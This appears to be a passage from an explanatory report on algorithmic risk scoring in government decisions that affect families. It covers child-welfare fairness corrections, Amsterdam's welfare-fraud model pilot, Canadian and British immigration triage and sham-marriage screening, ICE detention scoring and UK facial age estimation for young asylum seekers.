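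Purdy and Glass reply that a correction which hides race in the model's training also treats groups differently, but less openly and less effectively. They add that any difference in treatment serves the department's commitment to equity. Their first point is a good argument against preferring a hidden correction. The second probably wouldn't satisfy a court, which would ask whether the state needed racial thresholds and had tried alternatives. That need would be harder to show because Allegheny's racial gaps narrowed while it used the AFST without group thresholds.

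A separate threshold for Native American children might be easier to defend. US courts usually treat tribal membership as a political status rather than a race, and Purdy and Glass note that eligibility under the Indian Child Welfare Act is a federal designation. But Oregon's group also included children recorded simply as Native American. No court appears to have ruled on either set of thresholds before the state stopped using them.

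The law could also be a reason to correct the training data, as Amsterdam did, because the finished model then applies one threshold to everybody. But officials still use people's nationality or race to build the model, so the correction changes the legal dispute and may not settle it.

### Amsterdam's live test

Amsterdam tested a fairness correction on real applicants, though for welfare benefits rather than child protection. Its model, Smart Check, scored applications so that staff could decide which ones to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained several versions of the model and describes its analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city ran the reporters' tests on its confidential data and sent back the totals.

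The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and number of addresses. It used neither nationality nor gender. The original version still treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
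| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because needless investigations were the harm it most wanted to spread evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged.

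The city corrected this by reweighting the training records. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On past applications, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city hadn't checked the effect on people with children.

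In 2023 it ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The corrected model also failed the test of harm to families, because it sent more people for investigation with hardly any improvement in how often investigators found a problem.

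The causes are uncertain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training records were cases that deserved investigation, while the city's staff had flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not why the gap between men and women reversed. Some of the reversal may be chance. If about 15 percent of applicants were wrongly flagged, as in the earlier figures, random variation would often produce a gap of a tenth or more.

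The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*, reports that staff wanted another year to improve the model. The city's head of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

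Applicants then went back to caseworkers, who in the city's earlier check had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice to accept bias. He has a point, but ending the pilot avoided the additional investigations. The pilot can't show whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. The two published accounts differ on whether staff assessed the same applications alongside the model.

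Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing nationalities would not protect smaller groups such as migrant women. An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply equally to a perfectly balanced tool.

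The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check in the Dutch register of government algorithms still describes the model as treating almost all groups more equally than staff did. The entry marks the tool as out of use but omits the pilot's results. Oregon's evidence, like Amsterdam's before its pilot, showed better balance on past cases.

### The missing trial

No trial appears to have compared corrected with uncorrected scores in child protection. The randomised trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania compared a score with no score, so they don't show whether a correction would have helped or harmed anyone.

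Such a trial would be hard to run because the two versions of a score usually agree. In Oregon's reunification tool, the correction changed fewer than 500 of every 10,000 scores. An agency could save effort by randomising only the cases where the versions differ, showing staff one score or the other, and tracking the children's hospital visits, removals and months in care. It would need to report the results separately for each group, since a correction that helps one can harm another. Black children make up 5 percent of Oregon's reunification records. If they had the same share of the changed scores, 10,000 cases would include only about two dozen changed scores for Black children. One state would probably need many years to learn whether the correction had made them safer.

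## How are family visa and marriage applications scored?

Immigration triage software usually sorts applications into two or three streams, using either fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Officials rarely see a score like the AFST's, which runs from 1 to 20. Officers may settle a file in the easy stream by checking a few documents. For other files, they may run extra checks, ask for more evidence or consult a senior colleague.

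Governments defend this triage by pointing out that the software can't refuse anyone. But the stream affects how long a family waits, and an officer who examines a file more closely has more chances to find something wrong with it.

### What Canada's software may decide alone

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, assesses each application for eligibility and admissibility. To be eligible, an applicant must meet the programme's rules, such as being in a genuine relationship with a sponsor. To be admissible, the applicant must also pass criminal, security and medical checks. Software may approve eligibility without an officer, but officers still check admissibility and make the final decision. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, no tool can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

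| Start | Applications | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Visitor visas from China and India | Sorts files and approves the eligibility of some |
| April 2021 | Partners already in Canada | Approves the eligibility of routine cases |
| January 2022 | Visitor visas from all other countries | Same as for China and India |
| 2023 | Visitor and other temporary applications | Finds patterns in past fraud |
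| May 2024 | Partners abroad | Approves the eligibility of routine sponsors and partners |

IRCC's *Advanced analytics to speed up processing of overseas family class* (2024) describes separate tools for the sponsor in Canada and the partner abroad. The tools combine rules that officers wrote with rules that machine learning derived from earlier files. Anyone the tools don't approve goes to an officer for a full review.

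An application can end up in the slower stream for reasons unrelated to suspicion. IRCC's *PACP* (2023), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, mentions missing information and marriage or birth certificates from places whose documents officers seldom see. It also mentions dependent children, because an officer has to check that they are safe and that the move respects both parents' custody rights. Families with children are therefore more likely to be put in the slower stream.

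The 2023 fraud tool is different because it directs scrutiny towards people. It looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that an applicant had tried to misuse the system, for instance with forged documents. The department uses these patterns to choose new applications for extra checks. The officers who decide those applications don't see the tool's output directly, so that they won't refuse someone just because software flagged the file.

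IRCC also says it does not use "intelligent automation", which it defines as AI that learns and takes part in decisions. That is hard to reconcile with its tools for partner applications, which approve eligibility using machine-learned rules. The department could reasonably answer that its staff review the rules before anyone uses them.

### Faster for whom?

The main argument for triage is speed. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined the tool for partners already in the country. Applications that the software approved as eligible took 7.7 months on average, compared with 9.5 months for those that officers assessed. The department had finished 67 percent of the first group and 51 percent of the second.

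The gap doesn't show how much time the tool saved, because the tool picks out simple files that officers would probably have finished sooner anyway. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea got automatic approvals more often and waited less than average.

IRCC had meant to spend the time it saved on the harder files. The auditors found that it hadn't moved enough staff to them. They also found that it knew it was finishing the automatically approved files faster, to meet its admission targets, while others fell behind. IRCC replied that the tool doesn't put files on hold or give routine ones priority, and that complex files will always take longer. By the end of October 2023, IRCC had finished more than 63,500 applications that the tool had sorted.

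Both sides could be right. Suppose officers have 1,500 hours for 500 routine and 500 complex files, and each file takes three hours without the tool. With the tool, a routine file takes one hour.

| How officers work | Routine files finished | Complex files finished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool, taking both kinds equally | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| With the tool, taking both kinds equally | 375 | 375 | 750 |
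| With the tool, routine files first | 500 | 333 | 833 |

The tool helps people with complex files in both cases, but it helps them less when officers finish the routine files first. An annual admissions target gives officers an incentive to do that. The auditors couldn't tell whether people with complex files in Canada were better or worse off, because the department hadn't monitored whether waiting times fell for everyone. The department promised to start reporting on the difference in waiting times by January 2024, and to prepare a plan by April if more staff could reduce it. In May it extended the approach to partners abroad.

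Triage can also make decisions more consistent, since a rule treats identical files the same way whichever officer is on duty. Even the Public Law Project, a British legal charity that has fought the Home Office over its algorithms, accepts that automation can help applicants. In its 2021 *Written evidence (NTL0046)* to Parliament, the charity credited automated checks of tax and benefit records with speeding up many of the six million applications from EU citizens to stay in Britain after Brexit.

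### What applicants can find out

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a tool's risks, before using the tool. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published assessment of the visitor-visa tool. This tool also affects families, since parents often need a visitor visa to attend a wedding or help with a new baby.

Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 questions about risk invite a written explanation. The department's answers put the tool at level 2 of 4, or "moderate" impact, but rate its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department mentions bias tests, audit trails and a log of officers' overrides, but notes that many of these records aren't public. Its answers give little detail about which facts the software uses or how the software defines a complex file.

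A peer review by Canada's National Research Council describes the software as a decision tree, which sorts files through a series of simple tests. The reviewers endorsed retraining it every three months. Refusals are a small share of past decisions, so the developers left some approvals out of the training data to keep them from outweighing the refusals. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the tree because people can follow how it reaches a result. However, applicants don't see the tree, and the department doesn't tell officers its rules.

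To see how applicants coped, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. People compared bank balances, passports and waiting times to work out what officers wanted. One poster said Canada had refused a friend a visa for a four-hour stopover, partly because of insufficient funds, although the friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once wondered whether to apply again before the birth or wait a year. Das and colleagues conclude that the official documents make the tool understandable to reviewers but not to applicants, and that the assessment gives too little weight to the harm caused by waiting.

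The study is good evidence that posters were confused, but it is weak evidence about the software. Only about 5 percent of the posts belonged to the topics it analysed, people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post, and applicants would complain about refusals and delays under any system. One of the posters' guesses, that their country affected how Canada handled their files, has some basis because the department runs separate models for China, India and everywhere else. The department's assessment covers bias testing by gender but has little about nationality.

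### Red and green couples in Britain

In Britain, when a registrar refers an engaged couple to the Home Office, software rates them green or red, and red means that officials should investigate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021) reports that the current version dates from April 2019 and was trained on three years of earlier referrals. It replaced a system based on fixed rules.

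Couples with a red light may have to provide more documents, attend an interview and let officers visit their home. Couples who refuse can't marry. If officers decide that the relationship is a sham, the couple can still marry, but the foreign partner may lose the right to stay.

The tool uses eight criteria, and the Home Office has disclosed three. They are the age difference between the partners, the number of trips they have taken together, and any unusual behaviour that the registrar noticed. The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) records these criteria and approximate results by nationality, which a witness read from a Home Office graph:

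| Nationality of at least one partner | Red | Green | Marriages assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian or Greek | 20–25% | 75–80% | Fewer than 500 |
| Romanian or Albanian | 20–25% | 75–80% | Over about 1,250 each |
| Pakistani | About 15% | About 85% | Over about 1,250 |
| Indian | About 10% | About 90% | Over about 1,250 |

openDemocracy later reported a Public Law Project finding that officials were almost twice as likely to investigate marriages involving an Albanian as those involving a Bangladeshi, the next highest nationality.

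Accounts differ on whether the software uses nationality. The Bureau's reporters took the Home Office's equality assessment to mean that nationality data is used but does not decide the result. According to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the department denies that nationality is a factor. If the department is right, other criteria must produce the differences between nationalities. For example, a genuine couple may have taken no trips together because one partner's passport makes visas hard to get.

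The high rates for Greeks and Bulgarians, who were EU citizens, make more sense given the referral rules. At the time, registrars referred a couple when at least one partner came from outside Europe or lacked a suitable immigration status, so many of these couples probably included a partner who could gain a right to stay by marrying an EU citizen. Shams may have been more common among them, or officials may have suspected them more.

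### The fight over the hidden criteria

In November 2020 the Public Law Project asked for the full list of criteria, but not their weights. It argued that without the weights, nobody planning a sham marriage could be confident of getting past the software, and that people can't change some facts about themselves, such as their age. The Home Office replied that the list would help the organisers of sham marriages.

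The First-tier Tribunal read the hidden criteria in private and agreed with the Home Office that people could adapt their behaviour or answers if they knew them. It dismissed the appeal in February 2023. In February 2024 the Upper Tribunal rejected the charity's argument that this decision was irrational or lacked evidence (*Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024)). The worry about cheating is plausible, since an organiser could send a couple on a cheap weekend abroad, but the department had already disclosed the criterion about trips. Outsiders can't judge whether keeping the other five criteria secret prevents any further cheating.

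The tribunal partly agreed with the charity on discrimination, accepting that "there will be some indirect discrimination", which is close to what American lawyers call disparate impact. British law allows it if the government can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Home Office had told the Bureau that its system was "not indirectly biased". In its equality assessment, it said the criteria were more likely to apply to couples of certain nationalities, but did not count this as discrimination in itself.

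Later in February 2023 the Public Law Project sent the Home Office a formal letter, the first step towards a court case about the tool itself. The charity questioned whether an official reviewed every red light, and argued that some nationalities failed far more often than expected from their share of migration. That comparison is weak, because a group's share of migration doesn't determine how many of its marriages are shams. The charity's stronger objection was that the only evidence that these nationalities were more likely to be involved in shams came from the tool's own results.

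According to openDemocracy, the department agreed to keep a "human in the loop". No court appears to have ruled on the discrimination claim. The referral scheme continues, and the Home Office (2025) updated its guidance on marriage investigations in November.

### From traffic lights to "complexity"

From 2015, an earlier British tool openly used nationality to rate visa applications red, amber or green. ITPro reported that this Home Office streaming tool covered every entry visa. According to the Public Law Project, officers treated red applications with more suspicion, took longer over them and refused more of them. The campaign group Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, which brings legal cases about technology, sued the Home Office for racial discrimination.

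The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. Its lawyers wrote that the withdrawal did not mean the minister accepted the allegations (Johnston, for the news site PoliticsHome). The tool, which campaigners called a racist algorithm, was not a machine-learning system. In the Home Office's *Visas* (2024), a parliamentary answer, a minister described it as a system for visit visas and said that neither it nor its replacement used AI.

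The replacement sorts applications by "complexity" instead of risk. EIN, an immigration law news service, reported that the borders inspectorate examined its use for visit visas in winter 2022–23 and found it mostly working well. From 3 April 2025, the Home Office extended the approach to all marriage and family visas that its specialist teams handle, according to its *Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)* (2025).

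The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) describes a version introduced the same week for refugees' relatives. The software first compares each form with tables of phone numbers and email addresses from earlier fraudulent applications. It matches phone numbers on their last nine digits, so a caseworker has to confirm that the whole number is the same. The software then sorts cases by individual facts. Answering yes to any question about a criminal record makes a case complex. A case is non-complex if it involves a wife whom the refugee mentioned in an asylum interview, because officers can easily check the relationship.

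Junior officers handle most non-complex files. They can grant a visa but not refuse one, and must pass any doubts to a more senior officer. This streaming system improves on red ratings for nationality because an applicant's stream depends mostly on their own file. But a genuine applicant could still be put in the complex stream for using the phone of a relative or adviser who once helped with a fraudulent application.

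The guidance permits direct use of race or nationality with a minister's authorisation, and the Home Office keeps the full list of telling facts secret. Under the guidance, staff must not let the stream influence their decisions. But they record it in the case system under an option still called "Change risk rating", so the difference between complexity and risk may be less clear to them than it is in the guidance.

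### Why accuracy is hard to measure

To check the sorting, officials would need to know the truth about applicants in every stream, and they seldom do. Refused applicants have no outcome to check the decision against, which is the immigration version of selective labels. If a refused couple later separate, nobody can tell whether the marriage was a sham or the refusal ended it. If a sham marriage gets a green light and officers never investigate it, they will probably never discover the sham.

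The available checks can therefore mislead. Canada's quality assurance plan for partner applications tests whether the tool reaches the same decision as an officer, so a mistake that both make would count as a success. In the British system for refugees' relatives, a junior officer who has doubts about a file must move it to the complex stream before anyone can refuse it. That stream will therefore have more refusals even if the software sorts files at random, unless analysts separate the moved files from the rest.

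Counts of detected fraud have a different flaw, because they depend on whom officers investigate. Suppose two nationalities, A and B, each have 1,000 couples, 100 of them in sham marriages. Officers can investigate 400 couples a year, choosing at random within each group, and they always recognise a sham. They suspect A more, so they start with 240 couples from A and 160 from B. Each year they move 40 investigations to the group where they found more shams the year before.

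| Year | A investigated | B investigated | Shams found in A | Shams found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 160 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 280 | 120 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 320 | 80 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 360 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

By the fourth year, the records contain nine times as many sham marriages for group A as for the other group, although the groups are identical. The total found stays at 40 a year, so it doesn't reveal the error. If officers instead divided investigations in proportion to the sham marriages they found, they would split them 240 to 160 every year, and the records would keep seeming to confirm their initial suspicion.

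The department could spot this mistake by dividing the shams found by the number of investigations, which gives 10 percent for both groups every year. That works only if officers are equally fair to both. Suppose that in the first year they also wrongly labelled 12 of the 216 genuine couples they investigated in A as shams. They would record 36 shams from 240 investigations, or 15 percent, compared with 10 percent in B, and the extra suspicion of A would look justified.

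Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the Public Law Project, described several ways such a bias could enter the sham-marriage tool. Registrars must refer some couples but can choose whether to refer others. The tool also uses registrars' notes on couples' behaviour, and registrars may misread the manners of another culture. Investigators may have looked harder at couples with a ten-year age gap and so found more shams among them. A pattern that holds for most couples may also fail for a minority in which large age gaps are normal. Binns couldn't say which of these biases were present.

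The streaming tool's feedback loop was harder to detect because officers decided every application. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and officers would refuse 100 from each if they read all the files the same way. If a red rating leads them to refuse 150 from one country, its refusal rate is 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for the other. Dividing refusals by the number of files examined doesn't correct for this difference, because the rating caused the extra refusals. Chai Patel, legal policy director of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, argued that such refusals fed back into a nationality's risk score (EIN).

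Canada's fraud tool uses firmer evidence because officers must have confirmed the fraud. But officers can confirm fraud only in the files they check, so the same feedback loop can occur unless the department also checks some files that fit none of the tool's patterns.

To find such problems, outsiders would need the list of criteria and also results for each nationality, detailed enough to compare small groups. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated outside audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. When they removed or anonymised parts of the individual records, as agencies often do before sharing data, their estimates of the differences between groups became much less reliable.

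The Home Office could test its tool by investigating a random sample of couples, whatever their light, without telling investigators which light each couple had. In the example, 40 random investigations in each group would find about four sham marriages per group, but chance could easily produce two in one group and six in the other, so the department would have to continue the test for several years. The test would also be unpleasant for the genuine couples, about 36 of every 40, who would face interviews and perhaps home visits although nobody had reason to suspect them.

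## How do scores affect detained parents and children who arrive alone?

A parent whom immigration officers detain is separated from their children that day. Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whom to detain while an immigration case is pending. Officials said the RCA would make detention more uniform and limit it to people who might flee or endanger the public.

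### What the detention tool weighs

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the rules of ICE's risk assessment tool after a long freedom-of-information dispute and a lawsuit. An ICE officer enters facts about the person arrested. The software checks whether the law requires detention, rates the person's flight risk and danger to the public, and records any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness. It combines the results into a recommendation, which a supervisor approves or changes.

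ICE's risk assessment tool uses criminal history and employment, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, and family ties, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. Family can count in favour of release in two ways. A father whose wife and children live nearby has a reason to stay and attend his hearings, which bears on flight risk. If he is also their main carer, that is a reason to release him whatever his risk, and officials promised that the tool would identify people in his position.

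ICE detained 63 percent of the people with a special vulnerability whose detention the law didn't require. The category also covers health, gender identity and sexual orientation, so the rate for parents alone may differ.

The AFST's developers calculated its weights from past cases. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the RCA's risk factors and weights but received no document showing where they came from. Selective labels would make these factors and weights hard to test now, because no one can observe whether a detained person would have missed a hearing if released.

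### Same person, different recommendation

ICE adjusted the RCA because supervisors kept overriding it, whereas developers normally adjust a predictive model when its predictions turn out to be wrong. Evans and Koulish found that the agency changed the scores for some offences and the thresholds for each risk level, which moved people from a low to a moderate danger rating. For moderate cases, the software often made no recommendation, so a supervisor decided. ICE later replaced many of the flight-risk factors with the government's enforcement priorities.

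It also reduced the number of possible recommendations. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a May 2020 opinion, set out the plaintiffs' account of the changes:

| Could the tool recommend | From 2013 | From 2015 | From mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without bond? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release on bond? | Yes | No | No |
| Leaving it to a supervisor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detention without bond? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

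An ICE spokesman disputed one part of this account, telling reporters that the tool could still advise on bond. But the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, confirmed that it had removed "release" from the tool. It told the news site Quartz that the change brought the tool into line with President Trump's executive order against "catch and release", the practice of freeing migrants while they await their hearings.

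A mother with a job, no criminal record and children at school could therefore have been recommended for release in May 2017 but not in July, even though her circumstances had not changed and ICE had no new evidence that people like her absconded more often.

### The New York cases

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued in February 2020. They alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced policy of detaining almost everyone it arrested. Their evidence included ICE's own records, analysed by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford:

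| Outcome for people the tool rated low on both flight risk and danger | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

ICE denied having such a policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, said that officers considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a criminal conviction or pending charges. He added that more and more people released from detention across the country were missing their hearings.

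A change in whom ICE arrested could explain some of the overall fall in releases, but it doesn't readily explain the figures in the table, which covers only people the tool rated low-risk. The plaintiffs also claimed that the 2017 change made the tool rate long-standing residents high-risk (ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*). If so, a low rating had become harder to get, and the later low-risk group should have been safer to release than the earlier one. The missed hearings are a better argument for caution, but Joyce's statement, as the judge quoted it, gave no rate of missed hearings for low-risk people.

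It is harder to say how much the software contributed. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of the tool's records, found that officers overrode recommendations to release people well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain them. They kept following the tool after it stopped recommending release. The change therefore removed the advice that officers were most inclined to reject. In New York, the alleged policy began at about the same time, so Hausman's figures can't separate the software's effect from that of any instructions to staff.

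A detained parent's wait for a judge matters most to children. One plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui, lived in New York with his wife and daughters. ICE arrested him on 18 February 2020, about two weeks after the police arrested him for petty theft. He first saw an immigration judge on 3 March, and the judge gave him until 9 April to find a lawyer and prepare a request for bond. The complaint alleged that judges released about 40 percent of the people who eventually got a bond hearing. According to Evans and Koulish, the judges never see the RCA's result. Hausman's figures count decisions about adults, so they don't show how many children lost a parent's care or what happened to those children.

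In March 2020, Hellerstein ordered the office to return to individual assessments. He found that the plaintiffs could likely prove the policy existed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The parties settled in 2022, before any final ruling on that question. ICE still disputed the allegations, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

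The settlement required officers to consider release in every case it covered and to record their reasons. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*). President Biden was in office for most of those months, so the practice was not confined to one administration. A judge has since ordered ICE to comply and extended the court's monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

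In July 2025 ICE began treating most people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, a reading of the law that many federal district judges rejected. Where that reading applies, a low risk rating can't lead to release.

### Scores for people under electronic monitoring

ICE releases some people on condition that they accept supervision, which can include electronic monitoring and regular contact with a case manager. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the contract for this supervision at $2.2 billion. A second tool, the Hurricane Score, came to public attention in 2024. The US Department of Homeland Security says it indicates which participants are most likely to abscond, based on patterns among people who absconded before. Officers review each case periodically, and the department says the score helps them direct case managers'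 time while they still assess each person individually.

How a high score affects a family depends on what an officer does with it. A parent might have to report more often, which could mean missing a day's work each time, or might lose the chance of lighter supervision. The department argues that the score can reveal patterns that an officer reading thousands of files would miss. An accurate score could also help families by identifying parents who need little supervision.

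No independent test of the score's accuracy appears to be public, nor does any comparison of its errors for parents with those for other adults. Such a test would have to account for the effects of monitoring, which may prevent some people from absconding and gives officers more appointments at which to notice an absence.

### How the government vets sponsors

When a child reaches the US border without a parent, the Office of Refugee Resettlement looks first for a parent or legal guardian to act as sponsor, then close relatives, then more distant relatives or family friends. The sponsor fills in an application and provides proof of identity, address and relationship to the child. Staff interview the sponsor, search public records and sex-offender registries, and may also check fingerprints and child abuse registries. A 2008 anti-trafficking law requires a home study for some children, including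 trafficking victims and some children with disabilities.

The public record doesn't establish that the resettlement office uses a statistical score to rate sponsors. Its published procedures describe documents, database checks, interviews and staff judgement, but the office could also use software they don't mention. The DHS list that includes the Hurricane Score doesn't resolve the question, because the office belongs to the health department.

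Fixed rules can keep families apart without any score. In 2025 the office tightened its requirements for fingerprints, identity documents and proof of income, and children stayed in its care longer. A mother without an accepted identity document could fail to meet these requirements even if her home was safe.

A developer who wanted to build a sponsor score would struggle to find an outcome to train it to predict. Staff phone households about a month after a release, but an unanswered call may mean that someone is exploiting the child, that the family has a new number, or that the sponsor is afraid of immigration officers. There is no outcome for sponsors whom the office turned down.

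### Estimating a child's age from a photograph

Britain plans to use software at an earlier point, when officers decide whether a young asylum seeker is a child. If officers doubt a new arrival who has no documents and claims to be under 18, they treat the person as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. Otherwise the person goes to a local council as a child, and social workers may carry out a fuller assessment.

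The UK government wants officers, from 2027, to be able to compare their judgement of someone's age with a facial age estimate made by software. A developer trains the software on many photographs of people whose ages are known, and it estimates an age from a new photograph within seconds. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide issued in May, says that testing will run throughout 2026, that officers will use the tool only where they doubt someone's age, and that an officer will always decide. The department prefers it to X-rays and scans because it is quicker, cheaper and less intrusive.

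Officers need better information about age. One asylum seeker from central Africa told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that he was 16 when he arrived, but border officials judged him to be 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 17 percent of the people whom officers first judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were later found to be children. Jha's *Classified Before Heard* (2026) cites an official inspection of older cases, in which 22 of 29 people treated as adults turned out to be children. The 29 included only people whose cases a council later decided, so the sample probably overstates the error rate among all such decisions. The 17 percent figure may understate it, because a child whom nobody reassesses remains an adult in the records.

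### How far out the estimates are

The usual measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. The Home Office puts it at about 2.5 years for the best systems around ages 16 to 18. An error of that size could lead the software to estimate a 16-year-old's age as 18 or 19, and because the figure is an average, some errors are larger. Yoti, a company that sells the technology, reports 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, but its test photographs may not resemble those taken after a Channel crossing.

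Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025 that covered seven algorithms and 2.5 million images. Most of the images were visa and residence permit photographs, and only about 500 of the people shown had pictures taken when officers first met them. On average, the best supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. If its estimates are spread evenly around that average, it would classify more than half of 17-year-olds as adults.

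The journalists also analysed results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for Cognitec, the German company that won the Home Office contract. These are the shares of 16-year-olds whom its software classified as adults:

| Photographs | Share classified as adults |
|---|---|
| Taken by webcam at US border crossings | More than two thirds |
| Taken with proper lighting at an immigration office | More than a third |
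| West Africans, all types of photograph | More than half |
| Eastern Europeans, all types of photograph | Less than a quarter |

In the Home Office evaluation, the average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group among people whose ages officers questioned in 2025. The Home Office accepts that performance can vary with skin tone, but these published comparisons group people by region of origin or birth, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from skin tone.

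Differences by sex are less consistent. NIST found higher error rates for female faces in almost every test. But with Cognitec's software, 16-year-old boys were more likely than girls of that age to be misclassified in the border photographs and less likely in the better ones. Cognitec told the journalists that all the algorithms in the NIST tests show demographic bias, that its own bias is low compared with systems of similar accuracy, and that it is working to reduce it.

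### A higher threshold

The Home Office could protect more children by setting a "challenge age" above 18 and treating anyone with a lower estimate as a possible child. With Cognitec's software, this makes the ratio between groups worse. At a threshold of 18, a West African aged 16 is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European to be classified as an adult. At 24, the ratio is more than ten. The rates below are invented to show how that can happen:

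| Threshold | Group A, aged 16, classified as adults | Group B, aged 16, classified as adults | Ratio | Gap per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 52% | 24% | 2.2 | 280 |
| 24 | 5.5% | 0.5% | 11 | 50 |

The higher threshold is far safer for children in both groups, although it would look less fair on a balance score like Oregon's, which compares groups by ratio. The software would also classify many more people aged 18 to 23 as possible children, and some of them could be placed in schools or foster homes with younger teenagers. NIST publishes Cognitec's results only for people aged 16 and 25, so they don't show how often the software is wrong about 17-year-olds, or about the adults just over 18 whom a higher threshold would affect most. The Home Office guide doesn't set a threshold.

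### What a wrong result costs a child

A child whom officers classify as an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and can face detention and forced removal. The council's duty to house and look after the child no longer applies in the same way. The child also loses the right to have a responsible adult at the asylum interview, and the more generous benefit of the doubt that officials give to children's accounts. Jha argues that the timing makes errors worse, because the decision comes before a social worker gets involved and usually before the child has a lawyer.

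The software could still prevent some of these mistakes. An estimate of 17 might make two officers reconsider their view that a boy is 26. But people tend to defer to machines, so showing both officers an estimate of 22 could sway them both and make their judgements less independent. The government could find out which happens more often by comparing decisions made with and without the estimate, and following the young people until a council has assessed their ages. No such comparison appears to be public, and even a council's assessment is a judgement rather than proof of age.

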